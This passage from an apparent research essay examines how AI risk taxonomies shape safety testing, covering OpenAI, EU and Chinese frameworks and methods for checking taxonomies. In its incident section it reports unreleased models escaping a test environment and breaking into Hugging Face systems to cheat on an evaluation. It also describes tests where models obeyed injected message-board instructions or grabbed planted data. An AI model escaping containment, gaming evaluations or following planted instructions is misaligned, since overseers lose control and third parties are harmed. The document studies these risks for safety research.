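Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of measurement affecting which risks are listed. OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, yet it moved both out of the tracked categories, largely because the necessary information is secret. It still tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about such weapons, which is easier to measure but provides less evidence of what a model could help someone build.

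Persuasion is different, because OpenAI had already published tests of it and did not give measurability as the reason for removing it. The company said that its framework covers only a specific kind of severe harm, and that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It did not go through the five criteria. The last would probably have been an obstacle, since a campaign that gradually changes public opinion has no single moment when everyone feels the harm. Emotional dependence on chatbots would face the same obstacle. A list's criteria can therefore exclude slow harms even when people know how to test for them.

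OpenAI requires itself to measure every tracked category before a major release, so removing persuasion from the list ended the requirement to test it. The system card for its next models, o3 and o4-mini, came out a day after the new framework and gave results for the three remaining tracked categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These may limit the damage, but none measures how persuasive a new model is before its release.

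OpenAI also said that it continued to study its models' persuasive capabilities, so it may have run tests it didn't publish. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, describes a similar gap between doing work and having it recorded. Nurses in Iowa compiled a classification of nursing tasks so that hospitals would recognise work their records had ignored. Listing a task made it easier to count and pay for, but also made the nurses easier to monitor. Persuasion, by contrast, lost its regular entry in the system cards, so outsiders can no longer easily tell whether OpenAI is still testing it.

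Fortune (2025) also reported criticism from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). That change affects testing as directly as removing a category does, but comparing the two lists would not reveal it.

### Tests without a tracked category

OpenAI also tests for many harms that its Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports results for harassment, extremism, hate, self-harm, violence and sexual content. Graders can usually judge such content from a single response, which fits the second explanation.

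Emotional reliance fits this pattern less well, because neither version of the framework lists it, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of test for it. One checks whether the model keeps to stricter rules for users under 18. In the other, a simulated user talks to the model at length, adapting to its replies, and a grader checks every reply against OpenAI's policies, which takes considerably more work than grading one answer.

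OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company. The timing suggests that legal and public pressure played a part. The tests show that a developer will attempt a harder measurement if it has enough reason to. However, OpenAI also has a policy that its models should not encourage relationships that make users dependent, so emotional reliance was on one of the company's lists, though not its list of catastrophic risks.

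### Manipulation joins the EU's list

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its first draft, in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in March 2025, listed four. It kept harmful manipulation but no longer listed automated research and discrimination separately.

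The drafters also made it optional to assess some of the other risks. According to Fortune, some members of the European Parliament worried that testing models for their potential to spread disinformation and harm democracy had become voluntary.

The final version, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (July 2025), kept the four risks, which CSET says developers must always assess. Developers must also look for other risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they compile a list from broader types of risk, including risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society. Discrimination could return this way, but only if a developer identifies it as a systemic risk of its model.

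The Bench-2-CoP audit found that bias remains one of the most heavily tested subjects. Researchers had built most of those tests before the Code existed, so dropping discrimination from the main list was unlikely to make them disappear. Adding a risk with fewer tests is a better way to see whether the list affects testing.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the Code and with California's law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers the Code's four main risks. For each of cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, it defines three tiers of capability that evaluations can test for. At the top tier for cyber offence, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

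Harmful manipulation has no such tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but is in the early stages of working out how to assess this one. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than evaluations before release. Ten months after the EU added manipulation to its list, OpenAI had given it a heading and a definition but had not set a capability level that a test could check for.

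The argument for monitoring has some merit, because a political influence campaign depends on fake accounts, timing and an audience as well as persuasive text, and testing the model alone would miss most of that. But monitoring can detect campaigns only after they have begun, so it cannot replace a warning before release. Difficulty is also an incomplete explanation, since OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too.

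The company ran tests and published ratings when persuasion was on its own list, but wrote a policy without thresholds when a regulator listed manipulation. This may be because a company's own list reflects what its staff already want to test. The Code also left developers a good deal of freedom in how to assess each risk, and the European Commission could not fine them under the AI Act before August 2026, which may have contributed. The two categories also differ somewhat, because the Code's includes the distortion of people's behaviour as well as their opinions.

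Google's response looks more like what the first explanation predicts. In September 2025, two months after the final Code was published, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, and it then assessed Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation. However, its researchers had been publishing tests of persuasion since at least 2024. The Code may have led Google to turn this research into a regular test, or Google may have been about to do that anyway.

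Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found a similar mixture of responses among US law schools to a magazine's rankings. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) describes schools that changed their priorities, for example by spending more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some also improved their figures without improving the education, for example by temporarily hiring their own unemployed graduates. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a milder case of adapting paperwork to an outside list. The document used the Code's four main risks as its four headings, but the testing for manipulation had changed little.

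Law schools responded to rankings because applicants, donors and employers read them. AI developers may feel less pressure from outside tests. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent evaluators. It identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so. Still, if developers can usually give no public response to a bad result, they have little reason to worry about leaving a category empty.

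### China's minimum numbers of test questions

China's rules for generative AI services leave developers much less freedom over what they test. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document called TC260-003 in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and content too inaccurate or unreliable for its purpose. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

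Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. The minimums add up to

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions

and the developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. Inciting people to subvert state power must therefore have at least 50 questions, while violating someone's privacy may have only 20. No other case in this section connects a list to tests so directly, because the list is part of the instructions for testing. If TC260 added a 32nd risk to one of the last three groups, every developer that followed the rules would have to have at least 20 questions on it.

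The rules show less about where priorities come from. The Chinese government wanted to control political content long before chatbots existed, which explains why subversion is on the list and why it has the higher minimum. Testers then get the government's priorities from the list. The third explanation is therefore right about where the priorities come from, and the first is right about how they reach the tests.

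A minimum is also subject to Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made a narrower version of this point about monetary policy in 1975, observing that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Under the 2024 document, a developer can build its own question bank and do its own assessment. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer therefore has a reason to write questions its model will answer well.

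The pass mark also applies to all the questions together. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only the required minimum of 20 on privacy, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model could fail all ten, do equally badly on several other risks with the same minimum, and still pass.

TC260-003 guards against one way of gaming the rules, training a model to refuse anything sensitive. It requires one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, including harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese politics and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second, but a developer can still tune a model to both banks.

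Outsiders cannot easily check how well these rules work, because developers submit their assessments to the authorities and do not have to publish them. The rules are good evidence of what developers must do, but not of how seriously they do it.

In September 2026, TC260 also published a much broader classification, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society, the environment and human control. It covers AI agents that misuse their permissions, robots that injure people, and emotional dependence on machines that provide care or company. A bank of questions would not test many of these risks, such as an agent's misuse of a password.

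The two documents make it possible to check the explanations in future. If Chinese developers begin testing for the framework's new risks before any rule sets a minimum, the classification may be influencing them. If they wait for the rule, the minimum matters more than the classification.

### One incident that changed lists and tests

An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests how an outside event can affect both the list of risks and the testing. During an evaluation, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, looking for data that would help them cheat. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It said the new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and that models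 were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds.

The GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September, includes tests that OpenAI developed in response. One uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI hid a second piece of data in the surrounding test system that a well-behaved model would leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort and without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to retrieve it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that a result of zero on two planted targets is limited evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

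Another test is more relevant to the gap in multi-agent testing. An agent with a browsing task finds a message board containing instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, compared with 27% and 0% for Astra. The 2025 framework has no category for contact between independent agents. Its closest entry covers models that undermine their safeguards, for example by colluding with the models that oversee them. OpenAI seems to have developed this test in response to something that had happened, not to cover a category on a list.

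China's TC260 also describes, in its new framework, models that exploited weaknesses in a test environment, broke out and entered real systems to improve their scores. The framework names no company, but the description closely matches the Hugging Face breach. If it is the same incident, one event changed a Chinese taxonomy and an American company's tests within about two months, without either having to influence the other. Anyone who compared only the taxonomy and the tests could easily conclude, wrongly, that the taxonomy had led to the change in testing.

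OpenAI's list still affected what the company did next. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, where the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored all its tool use and paused work that did not meet the new standard, though the breach had already prompted some of these controls. A model's persuasive ability could not have triggered the same requirements, because the framework no longer had a threshold for persuasion.

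### Technical categories and people's rights

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) criticise taxonomies more broadly, arguing that they are never neutral because institutions build them for their own purposes. Presenting risk as a property of a model, they argue, leads people towards technical fixes and away from questions about who is accountable and what the people harmed can do about it. They point out that coverage of the Hugging Face breach focused on an out-of-control AI, although an independent investigation had described several human decisions that contributed to the breach.

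OpenAI's response partly fits their description. The new tests measure what a model does when it finds a forbidden target or a message from another agent. They don't measure how quickly staff act on a warning, even though, as Domino and Weedon note, an internal team had seen an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. A company could test this, for example by planting a false alarm and timing the response. But the example doesn't show that a taxonomy caused the omission. Developers have more experience testing models than testing their own management, and they may prefer not to publish evidence of their mistakes.

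Defenders of taxonomies can reply that naming a risk lets people see when it is neglected. Because persuasion had been a named category, critics noticed when OpenAI dropped it. The untested hazards in MLCommons' draft benchmark were visible for the same reason. Domino and Weedon accept part of this argument, since they say taxonomies give people the vocabulary they need to recognise risks and act on them.

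The reply works only for risks that someone has named. Suppose an AI system wrongly denies a woman housing benefit. A taxonomy with a category for discrimination might lead someone to test the system for bias, but not to check whether she can find out why she was refused, appeal to a person and get the money she is owed. Someone could add "lack of remedy" as a category and test for it by filing trial appeals. But naming a risk may not be enough. The EU's Code includes fundamental rights only among its broader types of risk, and the four risks that every developer must assess mostly concern dangerous capabilities.

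### How strong the causal evidence is

The evidence is strongest for lists that come with an instruction to test. China's rules specify the number of questions, and OpenAI's framework requires evaluations for every tracked category. There is much less evidence that a taxonomy changes testing merely by existing. The three cases were chosen because their lists are influential, so they probably overstate the effect that an ordinary academic taxonomy, which nobody has to follow, would have.

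The persuasion case concerns one company and one risk. The change in OpenAI's published tests is consistent with the idea that lists influence what gets tested, but the company could have lost interest in persuasion first and changed the list afterwards. Its criteria also show the reverse effect, with measurement deciding what gets listed, though it gave a different reason for dropping persuasion. For emotional reliance and the Hugging Face breach, the evidence for outside pressure is mainly timing.

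Better evidence would need more developers and a comparison group. Google and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, while Meta declined. Researchers could count each company's published tests of manipulation before and after July 2025, and do the same for a risk the Code doesn't single out, such as emotional dependence. The comparison would be imperfect, because the AI Act also applies to Meta and companies that sign may already be more interested in testing. Interviews with the people who plan the tests could help with the second problem, especially if researchers also asked for planning documents from before the list changed.

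## How to check whether a taxonomy is complete, consistent and useful

If a taxonomy influences what developers test, its faults can carry over into the tests. For example, a vague category may lead two companies to report results for different things under the same name. A careful method can still produce a poor list, so a description of how the taxonomy was built can't replace checks of the finished list.

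### Estimating how many risks are missing

Nobody has a full list of AI risks to compare a taxonomy with, but researchers can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many risks are missing from both. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

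With risks, two teams working separately take the place of the two catches. If one team lists n₁ risks, the other lists n₂, and m risks appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first team lists 40 risks, the second lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's risks, so its 40 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which makes the total about 40 × 30/20 = 60. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different risks, so about 10 are missing. Even under ideal conditions, the standard error is about 5, so the teams might have found everything or missed as many as 20.

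The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that no risk is much easier to find than another, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 100 risks, and 50 of them appear in papers that both teams have read. Each team lists 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the others. On average, the two lists will share 32 of the well-known risks and two of the obscure ones, so the estimate will be 50 × 50/34, or about 74. The teams have found 66 different risks between them, so they will think they have missed about eight when they have missed 34. The estimate also can't account for risks that neither team could have thought of.

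Teams with different backgrounds, such as nurses and security engineers, would share fewer sources. But if each team looks only at its own field, the estimate will be too high, because the teams will find fewer risks in common. With five shared risks instead of 20, the estimate in the first example would rise from 60 to 240.

Someone also has to decide which items on the two lists match. Slattery and colleagues point out that people use one name for different risks and different names for the same risk. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. If a strict judge accepted only 15 of the 20 matches, the estimate would rise from 60 to 80. Capture–recapture is therefore better suited to a narrow question, such as how many ways a particular chatbot can leak data, than to AI risks in general.

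Entries in incident databases are easier to match because they have names and dates, but an estimate of the total number of incidents could still be biased in two ways. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same sources, which would make the estimate too low. Differences in how the databases select incidents would make it too high. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases into 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them came from the OECD monitor alone, perhaps because its automated search takes in far more than volunteers submit to the others. It is hard to say which error would be larger.

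A simpler check is to see how much of an existing list a new method recovers. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, tested its keyword filter on 9,561 articles from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. The filter kept 9,138 of them (96%). This is a good result for the filter, but the test can't reveal kinds of harm that the two older databases also miss.

### Saturation in the MIT repository

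Researchers who sort interviews or documents into themes often stop collecting when new material no longer produces new themes. They call this point saturation, and the MIT AI Risk Repository seems to have reached it.

| Version | Documents | Risks extracted | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| March 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

After the first version, another 948 risks led to only one new subdomain. This may be because the 24 subdomains cover nearly everything people write about AI risk, or because they are broad enough to fit almost anything. A taxonomy with the single category "harm from AI" would need no new categories after its first document.

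The flat count is less impressive because Slattery and colleagues revised the categories until every relevant risk fitted, which guaranteed a good fit with the early documents. They also left 219 of the 1,725 risks (13%) out of the domain taxonomy because the descriptions lacked detail or didn't meet their definition of a risk. These exclusions may all be reasonable, but a missing category would probably show up first among the items that are hardest to classify.

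The number of subdomains also depends on how the team handles items that don't fit neatly. The team created a new subdomain for interacting AI systems but not for harm to animals. Different decisions about the same documents could have produced 23 subdomains or 25.

New documents that fit the categories are also weaker evidence of completeness if their writers have read the repository. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, Credo AI used the repository as a starting point for its own risk taxonomy. A framework developed that way would naturally fit MIT's categories. Saturation would be stronger evidence if the categories also covered unfamiliar material, such as insurance claims, trade union complaints or frameworks in languages other than English.

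### Testing a frozen taxonomy on later incidents

A harder test is to freeze the taxonomy's definitions on a certain date and have coders who had no part in writing them sort every incident recorded afterwards. The coders must be free to answer "no good fit", and the share of incidents that get this answer is the misfit rate. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* treats recorded incidents as reasonable material for testing risk frameworks, although it acknowledges the bias in what gets reported.

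Coders testing whether a taxonomy is complete need the option to reject every category. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted 9,001 incidents, far more than most tests would need, into the 24 MIT subdomains. But they told coders to choose one subdomain for each incident. The list of risks had no "other" category, although the list of types of damage did, so the results can't show how many incidents fitted badly.

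*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* did include the option. Twenty-six workers each sorted five scenarios about AI agents at work that the researchers had not used to build their taxonomy. The workers used the study's own taxonomy, the earlier taxonomy it extends, and MIT's. With each taxonomy, they classified between 96% and 98% of the 130 cases. The taxonomies differed by only one or two cases, far too few to rank them.

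The spread of scenarios across categories is more informative than the misfit rate. With MIT's taxonomy, the workers put 52% of the scenarios into one domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Some concentration is to be expected, because many of the scenarios concerned agents making mistakes, and the domain's subdomains could separate them further. Still, a low misfit rate is less impressive when half the cases fall into one domain. Anyone who reports a misfit rate should also show how the cases were spread across the categories.

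The existing taxonomy did badly on this kind of test in Popchanovska and colleagues' study, where about 40% of their labels for responses to AI failures didn't fit it. However, the researchers judged this themselves instead of asking independent coders to look for misfits. A misfit rate also needs a clearly stated denominator, because the same result can be reported as different percentages. The researchers also describe this one as a 67% expansion, because they divide the 9,629 new labels by the 14,365 that fitted instead of by the total.

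A taxonomy can fit every incident in a small sample and still miss many others. If coders sort n incidents and find no misfits, the true misfit rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is 10% for 30 incidents and 1% for 300. This limit applies only to the kinds of incident that people report. A single misfit could also matter more than hundreds of fits if it involved a catastrophe.

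One way to cover slower harms is to include articles that discuss a risk without describing a particular event. In a random sample of 2,000 news articles about AI, *RiskNet* classed 193 as reports of a concrete incident and 407 as discussions of risk. A slower harm such as emotional dependence on chatbots is more likely to appear among the 407. An article about it doesn't prove that anyone was harmed, but coders can use it to check whether the taxonomy has a category for such dependence.

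The Hugging Face breach of 2026, in which OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on an evaluation, shows what a success could look like. The August 2024 version of MIT's taxonomy already had a suitable category, a subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals. Its definition mentioned reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. But it is easy to pick a flattering example afterwards, so a proper test would include every incident after the taxonomy was frozen.

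A taxonomy that is exhaustive by logic, such as *TASRA*, would in principle always have a misfit rate of zero. A more useful test for such taxonomies is whether two people would put the same incident in the same category.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases that two coders put in the same category. This exaggerates how well they agree, because two people who chose at random would sometimes choose alike. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

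κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two coders watch 100 fake videos and label each one either "misinformation" or "deliberate misuse".

| | Coder B: misinformation | Coder B: deliberate misuse |
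|---|---|---|
| Coder A: misinformation | 40 | 10 |
| Coder A: deliberate misuse | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 videos. Each coder uses each label half the time, so by chance they would both choose "misinformation" for 25% of the videos and both choose "deliberate misuse" for another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60

If one category is much more common than the other, the same 80% agreement gives a far lower kappa. If each coder chooses "misinformation" for 85 of the 100 videos, they agree on 74.5% of them by chance (0.85² + 0.15²), and kappa falls to 0.22.

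In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can halt AI agents, two coders agreed on 91% of real incidents in a preliminary screen, but kappa was only 0.47, which implies they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. When they judged feasibility, they agreed on 60% of incidents and kappa was 0.32. *The Law of Stop* recommends reading kappa alongside raw agreement, since either can mislead on its own.

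### How consistently people and models classify risks

The MIT repository has no kappa because only one person coded each risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not formally tested whether outsiders can sort new risks reliably. In an early trial, two researchers deciding which documents to read agreed on 21 of 23 records, but the trial did not test whether they would assign risks to the same categories.

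Coders are likely to disagree sometimes, because even careful users describe the taxonomy differently. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, chose MIT's subdomains partly because they are mutually exclusive by design. But Slattery and colleagues write that many risks span several domains or subdomains. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could go under misinformation or malicious use. Two coders could classify such a case differently without either making a mistake.

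Several teams that classify incidents or company reports have published figures for how closely their coders agree. Some use the Jaccard index instead of kappa because their coders can give one item several labels. The index is the number of labels both coders chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder picks fraud and privacy and the other picks fraud and security, the index is 1/3. It does not correct for agreement that would occur by chance.

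The first two rows of the table come from Mengesha and colleagues, and the third comes from Allmendinger and colleagues. The fourth comes from *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents, and the last comes from Jaworski and Sutton's study of annual reports.

| What the coders decided | Measure | Two people | A model and a person | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
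| Whether an incident involved injury or damage by a self-driving vehicle | Kappa | 0.56 | 0.69 | – |
| Whether an incident involved a chatbot and self-harm | Kappa | 0.68 | 0.81 | – |
| Which of the 24 MIT subdomains an incident belonged to | Kappa | – | – | 0.88–0.90 |
| Which tags described a security incident | Jaccard | 0.71 | about 0.55 | – |
| Which of ten risks a company report mentioned | Jaccard | – | 0.33 | – |

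The rows are not directly comparable, since the tasks and measures differ. The first two rows are only weak evidence that a model agrees with people more than people agree with one another, because three people rated the self-driving cases and four rated the chatbot cases. One of those four agreed perfectly with the model, possibly because that person had seen its answers. Mengesha and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check. The human figure for security incidents is based on only five incidents.

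The highest agreement figures come from the study with the most detailed instructions. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote six rules for borderline cases. Under one of them, a fake political video counts as disinformation if a campaign, a state or a named group made or spread it, and as false information if it is a single fake and nobody has identified who was responsible. A rule like this helps coders agree, but it also means that the category can depend on how much a journalist found out, even though the effect on viewers may be the same.

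The rules don't settle every case. Suppose a man kills himself after months of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged his despair. His death could count as exposure to toxic content, which includes content about self-harm, or as overreliance. It could also count under AI system safety, because under one rule, cases in which a system misbehaves on its own belong in either that domain or misinformation. Someone counting deaths connected with emotional dependence would have to search all these categories.

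The two models in that study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both come from Anthropic and may have similar tendencies, so their agreement may overstate how often an unrelated coder would agree. The researchers also compared Opus with a person on 100 incidents and got a kappa of 0.92. That figure covers all the labels, including which company was involved, so it doesn't show how well they agreed on the risk category alone.

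High agreement within one study doesn't guarantee similar results in another. The domain of malicious actors and misuse makes up 43% of incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, but 22% in Rao and colleagues'. The samples cover different databases and years, which could explain the whole gap. But the coding rules may also contribute, since Allmendinger and colleagues count any deliberate use of AI to cause harm under this domain. Applying both methods to the same incidents would show whether the rules make a difference.

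Rao and colleagues had their model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes some random variation, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

Coders seem to find some classification questions harder than others. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two coders each classified the same 150 of the 1,331 incidents involving children before discussing them. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm and moderate on how the system had failed, as one would expect, since news reports usually contain more detail about the victim than about the software. A project that can have a second coder check only some of its labels should probably start with those for how the system failed.

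Some widely used labels are published without an agreement figure. MIT says its incident tracker agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another, but it has yet to publish the numbers. That standard is easy to meet if the experts often disagree. Labels can also follow an outdated version of a taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's page on its automatically generated MIT labels still describes 23 subdomains, omitting the one for interacting AI systems. If the labels also follow the older version, searching them for incidents of that kind would return none, even if some had occurred.

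When consistency is uncertain, researchers can check whether their conclusions hold when they change the categories. Allmendinger and colleagues found that half of the 1,901 incidents they matched to company filings belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. The share fell to 42% when they used MIT's seven domains instead of its 24 subdomains, and to 26% when they counted the disclosure of any AI harm as a match. Many incidents involved undisclosed risks under every version, but the share depended heavily on how finely the taxonomy divided risks.

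### Adoption and better decisions

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 360 citations of its work and 370,000 website users, and it publishes praise from people at companies and universities. This is good evidence that people find the repository worth consulting, but much weaker evidence that they make better decisions as a result. An organisation might adopt a taxonomy because it is free, because it comes from a famous university, or because its auditors already use it.

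In 2022, Kundisch and colleagues reviewed 164 articles about taxonomies in information systems and concluded that designers needed more guidance on evaluation. Under Nickerson and colleagues' earlier method, adoption was the only sufficient sign of usefulness. Kundisch and colleagues extended that method so that designers not only decide when to stop adding categories but also check whether the finished taxonomy does what its intended users need.

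A taxonomy is useful to researchers if it reveals patterns. Allmendinger and colleagues used the same categories for incidents and company filings, so they could compare the two. They found that the filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people share.

People who plan tests need a taxonomy that helps them find serious problems or decide which to look for first. One way to check a taxonomy's priorities is to compare them with what goes wrong in practice. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with incident data. Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, ranked first with the experts but twelfth in the incident data, while misinformation rose from thirteenth to second. Weighted kappa,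 a measure of agreement that penalises small differences in rank less than large ones, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the two rankings may agree no better than chance.

This suggests that a team working down the experts' list would reach some common problems late. The experts may still be right, since incident data could measure only 17 of the 20 risks and a rare attack can do more damage than a common error.

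The workers in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* also rated how easy each taxonomy was to use. On a seven-point scale, the study's taxonomy averaged 5.75 and the one it extends averaged 5.46. In direct comparisons, workers favoured the new taxonomy 54 times and the older one 30 times, with 46 ties. A family doctor explained that the new taxonomy captured what would happen to patients who were given the wrong medicine, while MIT's taxonomy emphasised the technical failure.

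The difference in ratings is small, and the statistical test treats the 130 ratings as independent although they came from only 26 people. The researchers were also comparing their own taxonomy with others, on the kind of scenario it was designed for. More importantly, a taxonomy can be easy to use and still be poor. The researchers left MIT's out of the direct comparison because the workers had put so many scenarios into one broad domain, which made the taxonomy look easier to use than it was. The ratings also don't measure whether a company would find more problems with one list than with another.

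### A randomised trial with red teams

A randomised trial could measure that directly. Suppose researchers recruit 84 red teams of three people and randomly assign them to three equal groups. One group gets no taxonomy, another gets MIT's seven domains, and the last gets all 24 subdomains with their definitions. Every team tests the same chatbot for two days with the same tools. The teams without a taxonomy get an equally long briefing on another subject, so that preparation time alone can't explain any difference.

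Before the trial, the researchers plant 20 flaws in the chatbot. Ten clearly belong to categories on the lists, such as revealing an email address that someone gave the chatbot earlier. The other ten are harder to connect with any label. For example, the chatbot might start to discourage users from seeing their friends after 30 messages. Only the definition of "overreliance and unsafe use" covers this, so the flaw would test whether people look beyond the labels. Assessors who don't know which group a team belongs to then judge what each team has found.

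| Outcome | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found that match a label | Whether the list helps people find the risks it names |
| Planted flaws found that match no label | Whether the list draws attention away from other risks |
| Serious failures found that nobody planted | Whether any benefit extends to problems the organisers didn't foresee |
| False alarms | Whether people report weak findings to fill every category |
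| Time to the first serious failure | Whether the list speeds up the work |

Comparing the total number of flaws found would not be enough, because a list could change what teams look for without helping them find more flaws overall. Suppose teams without a list find five of the ten labelled flaws and five of the others, while teams with a list find eight and two. That would be strong evidence that taxonomies influence testing, and a reason for caution about relying on a single one.

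The number of teams depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ flaws between two groups, when the results within each group have a standard deviation of σ, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

teams. If σ is 4 and a difference of three flaws would matter, n is about 28, which is where the total of 84 comes from. Correcting for comparisons among three groups would raise it somewhat. Detecting a difference of one flaw would take about 251 teams per group, and few organisers could afford that. AI agents could do the testing far more cheaply, but the results might not apply to people.

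The trial's organisers can plant only the flaws they can imagine, and a two-day exercise reveals little about how a company decides what to fix. To study that, a large company could give a taxonomy to some product teams, chosen at random, and withhold it from the others for a year. It could then compare which problems each team found before release, which ones the team fixed, and which ones customers discovered later. But teams in the same company talk to one another, so the taxonomy might spread to the comparison group before the year ends.
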